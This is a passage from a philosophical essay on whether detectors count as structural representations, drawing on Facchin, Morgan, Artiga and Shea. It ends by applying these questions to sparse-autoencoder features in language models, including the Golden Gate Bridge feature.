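Such a system couldn't detect when its simulation had drifted, so the fourth condition excludes it. A walker finds out that a map is bad when it keeps getting her lost, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski suggest how a brain might detect errors in its own model. The model predicts sensory input, and the difference between the predicted and actual input measures the model's error. The senses would then act as detectors that keep the map accurate. Some philosophers think the fourth condition is unnecessary, but Facchin would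 keep it, partly because it protects the account from trivial counterexamples.

### Reordering a detector's states

The bending strip in a thermostat seems to meet at least the first of these conditions. Its shapes form a series, as do the temperatures that cause them, and the shape for 33 °C is closer to the shape for 34 °C than to the shape for 17 °C. This might suggest that the thermostat works by exploiting a structural correspondence, which would make detectors structural representations too.

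Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the similarity makes no difference to how well the thermostat works. They imagine changing the thermostat so that the strip's shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The strip still takes the new shape at 33 °C and at no other temperature, and that shape still puts the furnace into the right state. The thermostat therefore regulates the room exactly as before, although the order of the strip's shapes no longer matches the order of the temperatures.

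Facchin gives a version with three temperatures. Suppose the strip is normally shortest when the room is cold and longest when it is hot. After the change, the strip is shortest when the room is hot, longest when it is mild, and in between when it is cold. The order of the lengths makes no difference as long as each length still has the right cause and effect.

A simple thermostat has one electrical contact, which the strip touches whenever it bends past a certain point. To reorder the shapes of an actual strip, an engineer would have to replace the contact with a separate switch for each shape. Even so, the contact responds only to the strip's current shape, not to how that shape compares with others. Facchin accepts that the order of the shapes plays no role, but thinks that another correspondence does, between the order of a detector's states in time and the order of events.

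Artiga makes the same point with light-sensitive cells in the eye, whose firing rate changes with the intensity of the light. One could list each firing rate with the light intensity that causes it and its effects on other cells. This list would fully explain how the cell does its job without including any relations between the entries.

### Four towns on a road

A small example shows what would make the relations matter. Four towns lie along a straight road, with Alton at 0 km, Barton at 3 km, Colby at 7 km and Denby at 12 km. Two computer programs use these numbers as codes for the towns. In both, typing a town's name puts its code into memory.

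One program, the *lookup*, gives visitors each town's market day. It stores a reply for each code: Monday for 0, Tuesday for 3, Thursday for 7 and Saturday for 12. The other program, the *subtractor*, gives the distance between two towns by subtracting the smaller code from the larger. For Barton and Denby, it computes 12 − 3 and returns "9 km".

In both programs, the difference between any two towns' codes equals the distance between the towns in kilometres, so both have the same structural correspondence. A researcher who looked only at the codes could work out the distances from either program.

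Now swap the two middle codes, so that typing "Barton" produces 7 and typing "Colby" produces 3. In the lookup, move the stored replies along with the codes, so that 7 now leads to Tuesday and 3 to Thursday. Every town still has its own code, and that code still leads to the right reply. All four market days are correct. In the subtractor, every town still has its own code too, and the program still subtracts the smaller code from the larger. These are its answers:

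| Towns | Actual distance | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alton and Barton | 3 km | 3 km | 7 km |
| Alton and Colby | 7 km | 7 km | 3 km |
| Alton and Denby | 12 km | 12 km | 12 km |
| Barton and Colby | 4 km | 4 km | 4 km |
| Barton and Denby | 9 km | 9 km | 5 km |
| Colby and Denby | 5 km | 5 km | 9 km |

Four of the six answers are now wrong. The distance between Barton and Colby is still correct only because swapping two numbers doesn't change the difference between them.

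The lookup could be repaired only because each of its codes has an effect of its own, which can move with the code. Without the repair, the lookup would have failed too, and would have sent visitors to Barton on Colby's market day. In the subtractor, the code 7 has no effect of its own. It leads to the answer "7 km" when the other code is 0, and to "5 km" when the other code is 12. Adding a step that swaps the 3s and 7s back before the subtraction would make the subtractor work again, but it would then be subtracting the numbers produced by that step, which have the original correspondence.

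A different change, adding 5 to every code, breaks the lookup but not the subtractor. The codes become 5, 8, 12 and 17, and the rest of both programs stays the same. The subtractor still gets all six distances right because the differences between the codes haven't changed. The lookup has no entry for 5, 8 or 17, and it gives Denby's market day for Colby, whose code is now 12.

The subtractor's result doesn't come from its answers being distances, because a lookup with a stored distance for each of the six pairs of towns would give the same answers. After a swap, moving the stored distances to the new pairs of codes would repair the lookup completely. If a fifth town opens at 16 km, the subtractor needs only the code 16 to give its distances to the others, which are 16, 13, 9 and 4 km, while the lookup needs four new entries. This is what Shea's word "systematically" adds, since the subtractor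 treats a difference of 4 in the same way whichever towns it separates.

Subtraction by itself doesn't make a structural representation either. When a person looks at something close, her eyes turn inwards, and they turn more the closer it is. Shea describes a simplified brain in which one neuron's firing rate tracks the angle of the left eye and another's tracks the angle of the right. The difference between the rates indicates how far away an object is, and guides the hand that reaches for it. This relation between two vehicles represents the object's distance. It doesn't represent a relation between the two eye angles, whereas the difference between two town codes does represent a relation between the towns.

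### Strengthening and weakening the match

The changes to the subtractor suggest a general test, which Artiga describes. If strengthening the correspondence between V and H makes a system more likely to succeed at its task, and weakening it makes success less likely, that is evidence that the system exploits the correspondence. Shea proposes a similar test and uses it to choose between several correspondences that might each explain the same success.

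Both the match and the success can come in degrees. Changing Colby's code from 7 to 8 damages the correspondence slightly, and the subtractor is wrong by 1 km on three distances, 3 km in total. Swapping the middle codes damages the correspondence more, and the errors total 16 km. Neither change affects the lookup, as long as its replies change along with the codes. Artiga applies the test to the cricket that flees from bats. Suppose its bat-sensitive cell fires 50 times faster when there is ultrasound than when there isn't, and an injection raises this to 100 times. If the cell still switches on and off at the right moments, the cricket escapes just as often.

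Gładziejewski and Miłkowski connect the test to the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, changing the first and nothing else would change the second. If success would rise and fall with the degree of similarity, the similarity is a cause of success. They imagine an experiment that distorts, by a measured amount, the co-activation of place cells in a rat that has learned a maze. If the rat is exploiting the correspondence, it should get worse at finding food roughly in proportion to the distortion.

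Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a system's vehicles, such as the codes or the place cells, determine what it does but not whether it succeeds. This is their reply to the objection that the vehicles do all the causal work and the similarity is just a description of them, since the only way to change the similarity is to change the vehicles or the world. For example, swapping the middle codes always changes the subtractor's answers. The swap makes them worse if Barton is at 3 km and Colby at 7 km, but it would correct four wrong answers if the towns were the other way round. Someone who knew only the codes couldn't say which would happen.

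Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect success to rise with similarity only up to a point. A map that showed every stone would be useless to a walker, and a detailed internal model takes time and resources to run. A model that fits past observations too closely also makes worse predictions.

A mechanism can pass the test even if nothing in it responds to the relation between its vehicles. Artiga gives the example of bees learning to connect a colour with nectar, which strengthens a link between the neural states for the two. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, while bees elsewhere feed in a field of sunflowers. Both groups learn a colour, but only the link between yellow and nectar matches a lasting connection in the world, so the garden bees are worse at finding food when the paint wears off. The correspondence affects how well the bees find food, but probably no part of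 a bee measures the strength of the link.

Artiga calls a mechanism *relation-sensitive* if one of its components responds to a relation between vehicles, and not only to each vehicle separately. The subtractor has such a component. A brain that has to track which properties belong to the same object might have one too. Different parts of the brain process colour and shape, and one hypothesis is that the neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when the same object is both. Neurons that respond when two signals arrive together could detect this synchrony. Shea requires relation-sensitivity for exploitation, so on his account the bees don't exploit the correspondence, although they benefit from it.

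Some philosophers have argued that artificial neural networks share the structure of the things they deal with, and that this makes them useful. Artiga replies that someone still has to show that a network performs worse when the match between relations gets weaker while every other correspondence stays the same. Keeping the other correspondences the same was easy in the lookup, where the replies could be moved along with the codes, but it is harder in a trained network. Changing the activations may give later layers inputs that they have no suitable response to, and performance could then fall for the same reason that the unrepaired lookup failed. A good experiment would therefore also need a change that alters the individual vehicles but preserves the relations between them, like adding 5 to every code.

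## Whether detectors are already structural representations

The example of the reordered thermostat was supposed to distinguish detectors from maps. Some philosophers reply that every detector has a structural correspondence to what it detects and couldn't work without that correspondence. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether a feature of a neural network is a detector or part of a map.

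### Fuel gauges and oil lights

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, discusses an example that Ramsey uses against detectors. Someone plants a tree where its shadow will cool the porch in the afternoon. She relies on the shadow moving with the sun, but she doesn't use it to find out where the sun is. Ramsey concludes that a system can use a thing's reliable responses without using the thing as a representation. Morgan points out that the shadow's length also corresponds structurally to the height of the sun, because the shadow lengthens as the sun gets lower. So if the example counts against detectors, it should also count against structural representations.

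Ramsey could answer that a structural representation has to guide its user's dealings with the target, and that nobody on the porch is dealing with the sun. But Dretske requires the same of detectors, since the state has to control behaviour whose success depends on the condition it indicates.

For an exact account of structural representation, Morgan turns to the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, for whom a system A represents a system B if:

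1. A corresponds structurally to B.
2. Causal relations maintain the correspondence, so that changes in B produce changes in A.
3. A is connected to the control of movement in a way that lets it guide the animal's behaviour towards B.

Morgan concludes that "Receptors just are structural representations." He thinks the last two conditions restate Dretske's account of a detector, and that any detector meets the first. For example, fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies with temperature and helps them avoid heat. Differences between levels of activity match differences between temperatures, as the positions of a fuel gauge's needle match amounts of petrol. An oil light has only two states, so its correspondence is very simple. Morgan still calls it a measuring instrument, though it makes fewer distinctions than the gauge.

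His main example is the body's daily clock, a chemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun. Gallistel counts such clocks as structural representations, and Dretske counts them as representations on his own account. A cavefish from Somalia, whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years, has a clock with a 47-hour cycle. The clock helps run the fish's metabolism but doesn't track anything outside the fish, so it isn't a representation on either account.

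Nirshberg and Shapiro took a similar position in a 2021 paper subtitled *A Difference in Degree, Not Kind*. According to Facchin, they hold that the two kinds of representation share a common fate. Morgan also accepts that some correspondences are much richer than others, but he denies that richness distinguishes representations from everything else.

Gallistel's third condition, as Morgan uses it, is the weak point. It requires A to guide behaviour, but doesn't require the behaviour to depend on relations between A's states. Morgan defends this with an example that Ramsey accepts as a structural representation, a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and steers the car round an S-shaped road. This is hardly reasoning, and the groove is no more sophisticated than a thermostat's strip. But the order of the bends matters, because swapping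 the left and right bends would send the car off the road, whereas reordering the strip's states did no such harm.

Morgan gives a better reason for caution about the word "detector" in neural networks. In 1988 Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out the shape of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded much like the cells in the visual cortex that researchers call edge detectors. The stimuli these units responded to most strongly suggested that they detected edges, but when Lehky and Sejnowski examined what the units did for the rest of the network, they concluded that the units helped to extract the curvature of surfaces instead.

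### A match that no detector can lack

Facchin tries to close the gap in the case against the distinction. He argues that some detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions, which require a similarity that guides action, a vehicle that can work apart from its target, and detectable errors. He starts from the order of the thermostat's states in time. Suppose the strip has one state for cold, one for mild and one for hot:

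| Time | Room | Working strip | Faulty strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Cold | State for cold | State for cold |
| 12:00 | Mild | State for mild | State for hot |
| 16:00 | Hot | State for hot | State for mild |

In the working strip, the state for mild follows the state for cold after four hours, just as mild weather follows cold. In the faulty strip, the state for hot comes next, so at noon the furnace behaves as it should in a hot room. The thermostat malfunctions because its states no longer match the temperatures over time. Facchin infers that the thermostat depends on a structural correspondence after all, between the order of its states and the order of the temperatures.

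He then argues that every detector must have this correspondence. If a strip's states didn't match the room's temperature over time, the room could be at any temperature whenever the strip returned to its state for cold. If the room were cold half the time, the probability of cold given that state would still be 0.5. By Dretske's definition the state would then indicate nothing, and the strip wouldn't be a detector.

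A reviewer of the paper offered litmus paper as a counterexample. If someone dips a strip into an acid, takes it out and dilutes the acid with water, the acidity changes but the strip's colour doesn't, although the strip still seems to be a detector. Facchin replies that the strip now misindicates the liquid's acidity. The match in time fails for exactly as long as the strip misindicates, and it returns when somebody dips the strip again. Facchin applies the same reasoning to the vervets, whose alarm calls need not match the heights of the predators but do have to come in the order in which the predators appear.

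The argument succeeds in showing that detection brings some correspondence with it, but is less successful in showing that the system exploits that correspondence. If each state occurs when its own condition does, the order of the states must match the order of the conditions. Nobody could weaken this match in order while leaving the individual links intact, so the test that Artiga and Shea propose cannot be applied here. The thermostat's electrical contact is also unaffected by what the strip was doing four hours earlier.

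A shop doorway has two light beams across it, each an ordinary detector. A counter adds one if a customer breaks the outer beam first and subtracts one if she breaks the inner beam first. The counter responds to the order of the two beams' states, which indicates whether she is entering or leaving, and neither state indicates this by itself. Facchin's argument would put the counter in the same class as the thermostat, because the outputs of both go wrong when the order in time goes wrong, but only the counter has a component that responds to the order.

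### Robots out of contact

The other two conditions look harder for a detector to meet. A thermometer shielded from a room's warmth stops indicating the room's temperature. In response, Facchin points to robots built almost entirely from detectors.

In 1984 Valentino Braitenberg described a vehicle with two light sensors at the front, each of which drives the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is straight ahead, both wheels turn and the vehicle drives towards it. If the lamp is off to one side, only one sensor responds, so only one wheel turns and the vehicle swings round to face the lamp. It swings round because the other sensor is inactive, so a sensor that the light doesn't reach helps to steer.

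In this case, one sensor is still in contact with the lamp. DidaBots, robots that gather scattered cubes into clusters, push cubes without sensing them. They have sensors only at the sides, and they turn away from any cube that these sensors detect. A DidaBot can't sense what is directly ahead, so it runs into cubes and pushes them along. When a side sensor detects a second cube, the robot turns away and leaves the first cube near the second. The robot pushes a cube only while none of its sensors responds to any cube, so Facchin counts the sensors as weakly decoupled from the cube.

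Facchin's example of strong decoupling comes from Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, who used a process modelled on evolution to design a network that kept a robot's camera on a moving target. When the target was out of view, the robot turned on the spot until it found the target. A touch detector in the network started the turning by feeding its own noisy output back into itself, without any signal from outside. Facchin concludes that a detector can start behaviour towards a target even when the whole robot has no contact with it.

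These cases show that detectors can influence behaviour when their usual cause is absent, but it isn't clear that they show a detector standing in for its own target, as a map read at home stands in for a distant city. A silent light sensor correctly indicates that no light is reaching it. The touch unit had no contact with the moving target, but it had never been a detector of that target.

Bovet's robot has a separate small network for each sense and for its motors. In each network, one group of units registers the current state of that sense, and a second group takes on the state expected from the robot's other signals. When the wheels are driving forward, for example, the second group in the visual network takes on the state for an expanding scene. A third group detects the robot's errors by responding to the difference between the first two groups, and these differences drive the motors.

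Bovet and Pfeifer tested the robot in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm, and it learned to turn towards the side on which it had felt a cue. At the start of each run it had no contact with the reward. It set off because of a mismatch that its designer had built into the network for its battery level. Facchin says the detectors in this robot meet all four conditions together. However, the robot lacks contact with the reward at the start, while the errors concern what it senses from one moment to the next, so it is hard to identify one vehicle that meets all four conditions with respect to one target.

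### The alarm with a capacitor

Facchin also describes an imaginary device in which a single vehicle seems to do so. In an optical smoke alarm, smoke deflects a beam of light onto a sensitive surface, which closes a switch and sounds the alarm. Suppose that fires in one building also produce poisonous fumes that linger after the fire is out. The alarm can't detect these fumes because they are too heavy to reach the ceiling.

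An engineer solves the problem by putting a capacitor, which stores electric charge, between the switch and the alarm. The capacitor charges while the fire keeps the switch closed, then slowly discharges and keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes, although the fumes never touch the device.

By Facchin's reasoning, the capacitor meets the first two conditions because its charge has to rise and fall in time with the fumes. Otherwise the alarm would stop too soon or ring too long. It meets the third because it has no contact with the fumes. To meet the fourth, the engineer adds a timer that cuts off the alarm after a set period, and a heat-sensitive strip that stops the timer if the temperature rises. If no heat arrives, there was probably no fire, and the device has corrected its own false alarm.

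Facchin argues that the capacitor is just a battery that keeps a bell ringing. An engineer can explain everything the device does without mentioning representation, just as she can with a thermostat. If this component satisfies the four conditions, they don't describe what it takes to function as a representation.

A defender of the conditions could reply that the capacitor is a very simple structural representation. Facchin answers that the timer doesn't change how the capacitor works. Without the timer, the capacitor fails the fourth condition, so by Gładziejewski's standard it isn't a representation, and it is hard to see how adding a part elsewhere would make it one. This argument is effective against the fourth condition, but less so against someone who drops that condition, because she can say that the capacitor was a representation all along. Its discharge is an internal process that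 runs down as the fumes clear, much as the imaginary system of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski copes with its surroundings by simulating them.

The device also detects fewer kinds of error than it seems to, because the timer checks whether there was a fire but not whether any fumes remain. If the ventilation broke down, the capacitor would run out and the alarm would stop while fumes remained, and nothing in the device would register the mistake.

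### Two conclusions from one premise

Morgan and Facchin agree that some detectors meet the standard conditions for being structural representations. Ramsey holds that structural representations are representations and that detectors are not. These three claims can't all be true. Morgan denies that detectors are disqualified, so on his view they have as good a claim to be representations as structural representations do, and a unit that responds to an edge may represent in the same sense as a map does. Facchin accepts that detectors are not representations, and concludes that meeting the conditions doesn't make something a representation. If he is right, a researcher who showed that a map-like arrangement in a network met Gładziejewski's conditions would not yet have shown that it was a representation.

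Both conclusions are narrower than they may sound. Morgan denies that structural representations are distinctively mental, since plants have daily clocks too, and he thinks that explaining memory and imagination requires a richer notion. Facchin leaves room for another kind of representation, which Ramsey calls input-output representation. If a network computes the probability that a picture shows a cat, some of its states have to stand for the numbers in the calculation, and those states might meet the job description challenge whether or not structural representations do.

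Facchin no longer accepts his own argument. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, he says that philosophers have used "structural representation" for several different things. A map is one vehicle whose parts match the parts of its target. A thermometer has many states, which it occupies one at a time, and it is the whole series of states that matches a series of temperatures. He calls a graded detector's range of states a structural space, and the order of any detector's states in time a structural dynamics. Gładziejewski's first two conditions concern maps, so a detector doesn't meet them just by having a space or a dynamics.

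This distinction matters for describing neural networks. Each input produces only one point in a layer's activation space, so a map-like arrangement of points for many cities usually exists only across many inputs. In Facchin's terms, this arrangement is a structural space and not yet a map, unless the network has several of the points available at once and uses the relations between them.

### Artiga's five definitions

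Artiga thinks that the two sides have been talking at cross-purposes. Both say that a structural representation is one whose correspondence to a target the system *uses*, but they mean different things by "uses". He sets out five definitions, each stricter than the last, and finds a mechanism that meets each of them:

| What the definition requires | Mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The correspondence helps explain how the system uses its individual vehicles successfully | Cricket hearing |
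| The system uses the relations between vehicles as well | Associative learning |
| Some component responds to those relations | Neural synchrony |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles | Template matching |
| The system can use the vehicles off-line | A rat's cognitive map |

Each mechanism meets the requirements above it in the table as well as its own, and seems to fail the one below.

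The cricket's bat-sensitive cell fires 50 times as fast when there is ultrasound, which might have 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The ratio between the cell's two firing rates therefore corresponds to the ratio between the two sound frequencies. Under the loosest definition, this makes the cell a structural representation, and Artiga grants that Morgan, Nirshberg and Shapiro, and Facchin are probably right about that definition. But the cricket escapes because each state of the cell occurs at the right time. It makes no use of the ratio between the firing rates, so the cell fails the second definition.

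Associative learning meets the second definition, as the bees in the painted garden showed. Bees also learn to stick out their tongues at an odour that regularly comes with sugar, and they connect sugar with odours and colours more easily than with other kinds of stimulus. Pigeons connect food more easily with a light than with a tone, and the reverse is true of danger. Artiga takes this as a sign that the learning mechanism follows lasting connections in the world. But the mechanism may be just two linked detectors, so those who want to set structural representations apart, whom Artiga calls structuralists, can't be satisfied with the second definition either.

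The third definition, Shea's, requires relation-sensitivity. Kreiter and Singer's recordings in an awake macaque give some support to the hypothesis that neurons fire in synchrony when they respond to properties of the same object. Two cells that respond to neighbouring parts of the scene fired in synchrony when a single bar moved across both parts, but not when two separate bars did. How much the brain relies on such synchrony is still a matter of speculation.

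Synchrony always means that two properties belong to one object. Artiga borrows a distinction from Gallistel to describe richer correspondences. A correspondence is rich if the system can do several kinds of mathematics with it and get useful results. The numbers on football shirts are not rich in this sense, because they support only one inference. If the player who scored and the player who committed a foul both wore 9, they were the same player, but adding two shirt numbers gives nothing useful.

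Some animals seem to do so when they return to a place where they found food. In *template matching*, an insect stores a snapshot of the scene at the food and later compares it with what it sees. Researchers disagree about how bees compute the difference, but one model uses arrows. Imagine food at the origin of a grid and a single tree 4 metres to the north. The bee stores the direction from the tree to the food as an arrow of length 1, which is (0, −1). Later it is 3 metres east of the food, and the arrow from the tree to the bee is (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting the current arrow from the stored one gives

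(0, −1) − (0.6, −0.8) = (−0.6, −0.2)

which points west and slightly south, roughly towards the food. One metre east of the food, the same subtraction gives about (−0.24, −0.03), which is shorter and points almost due west. By moving so as to shrink the difference, the bee gets closer to the food. With several landmarks, the bee would average their arrows before subtracting.

The bee would be worse at finding food if the arrows did not match the positions, some component responds to the difference, and the calculation involves more than one operation. According to Artiga, template matching lacks the independence of a rat that rehearses a route before setting off. His fifth definition adds a requirement of off-line use, which the rat's cognitive map meets if the usual account of preplay is right.

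### Whether structure does the work

Artiga's definitions answer Morgan and Facchin because they exclude detectors like the cricket's at the second step. But he doesn't think the definitions save the view that structural representations are the clearest cases of representation *because* they exploit a structural correspondence.

Artiga's main doubt comes from comparing the two ends of the table. The cricket's cell and the rat's map both depend, in some sense, on a structural correspondence, but only the map is a clear case of representation, and only the map can work off-line. There is also an independent reason to connect the two. People can think about a city they have left, or one that has never existed, and this seems hard to explain without something that stands in for the city. So the obvious explanation of the difference is that off-line use, rather than the correspondence, makes the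 map a representation. Artiga admits that this is an inference to the best explanation and could be wrong.

A structuralist could say that off-line use depends on the correspondence. Morgan describes the natural thought that a shared structure is what lets one system stand in for another that is out of reach. This is true of some off-line uses but not others. The lookup program can give Barton's market day to someone who is nowhere near Barton without comparing any codes, but the subtractor has to compare them. If planning is more like subtraction than like looking up an answer, Artiga's comparison understates what the correspondence contributes. He accepts that the correspondence can explain success, but questions whether it explains why something is a representation.

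He also has doubts about the stricter definitions themselves. Scientists want concepts that pick out properties which tend to occur together, and the properties in his table don't seem to. A daily clock can run for some days without light, so a detector can work off-line. A system can have a component that is sensitive to relations without doing any rich mathematics or working off-line. He compares the problem to the philosopher Paul Griffiths's criticism of the word "innate", which combines the ideas of being fixed in development, typical of a species and an intended outcome of evolution. Since these don't reliably occur together, the word can lead people to infer one from another, and "structural representation" could mislead in the same way.

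### Finding the mapping

All of these definitions begin with a correspondence, and even that is difficult to establish in a brain. Facchin argues in a separate 2024 paper that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in a brain, whether in single neurons or in larger patterns of activity. He uses Gładziejewski's demanding definition, however, and others, including Gualtiero Piccinini, claim that neuroscientists have observed structural representations.

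Part of the difficulty is that a correspondence requires a mapping from vehicles to things, and the vehicles themselves don't specify one. The town codes 0, 3, 7 and 12 match four towns on a road, but they match midnight, 3 a.m., 7 a.m. and noon equally well. Someone who found only the codes and the subtraction in a program couldn't tell whether it was computing distances or hours.

If we map each neuron onto whatever it responds to most reliably, detection determines what the map represents. This raises Fodor's problem, because a neuron that responds to one thing usually responds to others. The animal's surroundings can help determine what the pattern maps while the animal is acting on them. If a rat is using the pattern to get through a maze, the pattern presumably maps that maze and not another with the same layout. But this doesn't help when the animal uses the pattern off-line, which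 seemed to be the most important use.

Ramsey suggests that the question scientists are investigating settles what a pattern maps. If they want to explain how a rat finds its way home, the pattern maps the rat's environment and not some arrangement of stars. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then not have been maps of anything in particular until scientists studied them. Shea avoids this problem by looking for the relation that directly explains the animal's success, but this requires knowing what the system does with the pattern as well as what the pattern matches.

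### Questions for a network feature

Researchers who find a structure in an artificial network are in a better position. They can record every activation, repeat any input and change any number. They can also ask Artiga's questions separately, without first deciding where on his scale representation begins:

1. Which relations among the activations match which relations in the world, and what fixes the mapping apart from the researchers' own labels?
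2. Does the network do worse when this match gets weaker, even if each activation keeps its own causes and effects?
3. Does a later component respond to the relation between two activations, and not only to each of them?
4. Does the network perform several operations on the activations, such as ordering, adding and averaging, or just one?
5. Does the network use them when nothing in its input concerns the target?

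Model A, which chose between a coat and a T-shirt, meets some of the conditions for structural representation but not others. Its reading rises with the temperature in the sentence, so relations among its activations match relations among temperatures. But it compares one reading at a time with a fixed number, as a thermostat does, and has no component that responds to the relation between two readings. A model that subtracted Oslo's reading from Madrid's to decide which city was warmer would have such a component.

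The fifth question must be adjusted for a language model, which receives text about cities but never has contact with one. The nearest equivalent is using the vehicle for something the text doesn't mention, such as a town between two others. A network could do this with stored facts alone, as the lookup does for a visitor who is still at home, so a "yes" to the fifth question doesn't imply a "yes" to the third.

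## Sparse-autoencoder features

To ask these questions about a language model, researchers first have to choose which vehicles to study. Many single units respond to unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder instead of single units, which produces a list of candidate vehicles, sometimes millions long.

### More features than dimensions

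*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the mixed units by *superposition*, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. A sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a network has room for only as many as it has dimensions. It can use more directions if it tolerates some interference between them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network encoded four of them, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it encoded all five, with directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

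The scheme works only if the features are rare, because some pairs of features interfere when both are present. Suppose one of the five is present with strength 1. The vector's component is then 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along the directions of its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. If the network ignores components of 0.31 or less, only the correct feature is left. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both present with strength 1, their vectors add up to one that points along the direction between them. The component along that direction is 0.62, though its feature is absent, and the components along the directions of the two features that are present are only 0.19.

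A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so interference between features can be much smaller. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks but thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. If language models do use superposition, the directions that represent features won't line up with single units, and researchers will have to search for them.

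### Encoder and decoder

A sparse autoencoder has a *dictionary* with many more entries than the layer has units. Each entry has a direction, and also some weights and a bias that determine how active the entry is. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use formulas that come to this, where x is an activation vector:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

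loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in wᵢ, adds the results and the bias bᵢ, and replaces a negative total with zero. This gives the activation fᵢ of entry i. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each entry's direction by its activation, then adds the results and a constant vector c to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the loss small over many tokens. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse because it favours reconstructions from few entries.

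Researchers call the entries "features" too, but an entry is at most the vehicle of one.

Here is a dictionary of three entries for a layer with two units, where c is zero:

| Entry | Encoder weights | Bias | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| San Francisco | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Golden Gate Bridge | (2, 2) | −5.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Suppose a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge produces the activations (1.8, 2.5). The first two entries are 1.8 − 2.5 = −0.7 and −3.6 + 2.5 = −1.1, which both become 0. The third is 3.6 + 5 − 5.6 = 3. The reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the squared error is 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the loss is 0.31.

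The first two entries could have reconstructed the vector perfectly, with activations of 1.8 and 2.5. But the penalty would then have been 0.43, so training favours the single entry. If λ were below about 0.008, the pair would have the lower loss. The vehicles the researchers find therefore depend partly on their choice of λ, even though the network is the same either way.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the middle layer of the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

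Later variants mostly change how the encoder switches entries off. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more entries than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

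### Labels from the most active texts

Training produces entries without labels. To label one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the entry is most active, and look for what they have in common, often with the help of another language model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the label depends on a set of examples rather than on the direction.

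Neuroscientists often label neurons in the same way, as did the connectionists whom Ramsey questioned. Templeton and colleagues asked for more than a list of examples. They wanted the labelled concept to be reliably present when an entry is active, and changes to the entry's activation to produce related changes in behaviour. Together, these requirements are almost word for word the definition of a detector.

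*Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the first requirement specificity. It is Dretske's P(T|V), the probability of the condition given the state. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 passages for each of four chosen features matched the feature's label, on a scale from 0 to 3. Passages with strong activations matched the labels well, and passages with weak activations matched less well. It was harder to measure how often a feature is active when its concept is present. The two probabilities can differ a lot, as with the smoke alarm near the bathroom, which went off in nearly every fire but also gave many false alarms.

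Testing a feature on contrasting cases can rule out some labels. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python code, so it might have detected typing errors or something specific to Python. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on attempts to divide by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it responds to a broad range of errors in code.

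There may be no label that fits an entry exactly, however many cases researchers try. Zhang and colleagues show that an entry with a simple ReLU encoder is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If a concept's examples are surrounded by other things, no such boundary can separate them. Picking out the concept then takes several entries, each of which is also active on other things.

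### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The most famous entry came from the largest of the three dictionaries. Nearly all its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text. They ran the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this entry was the most active on average in every one.

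The label of the Golden Gate Bridge feature describes only its strong activations. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time this feature is active, the text isn't about the bridge. A commenter on the post suggested ignoring activations below about half the maximum. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, which is a reason to care most about them. But later layers receive the weak activations too, and the network doesn't necessarily use a threshold that researchers choose for convenience. Deciding which activations count as "on" would require knowing what the network does with them.

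Templeton and colleagues also fixed the entry's activation at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions, and the model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly put a version of the model online with the entry turned up, and reported in its post *Golden Gate Claude* that the replies began to focus on the bridge.

This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model uses a structure. The experiment changed one number, and its result doesn't depend on how this entry's direction relates to any other entry's.

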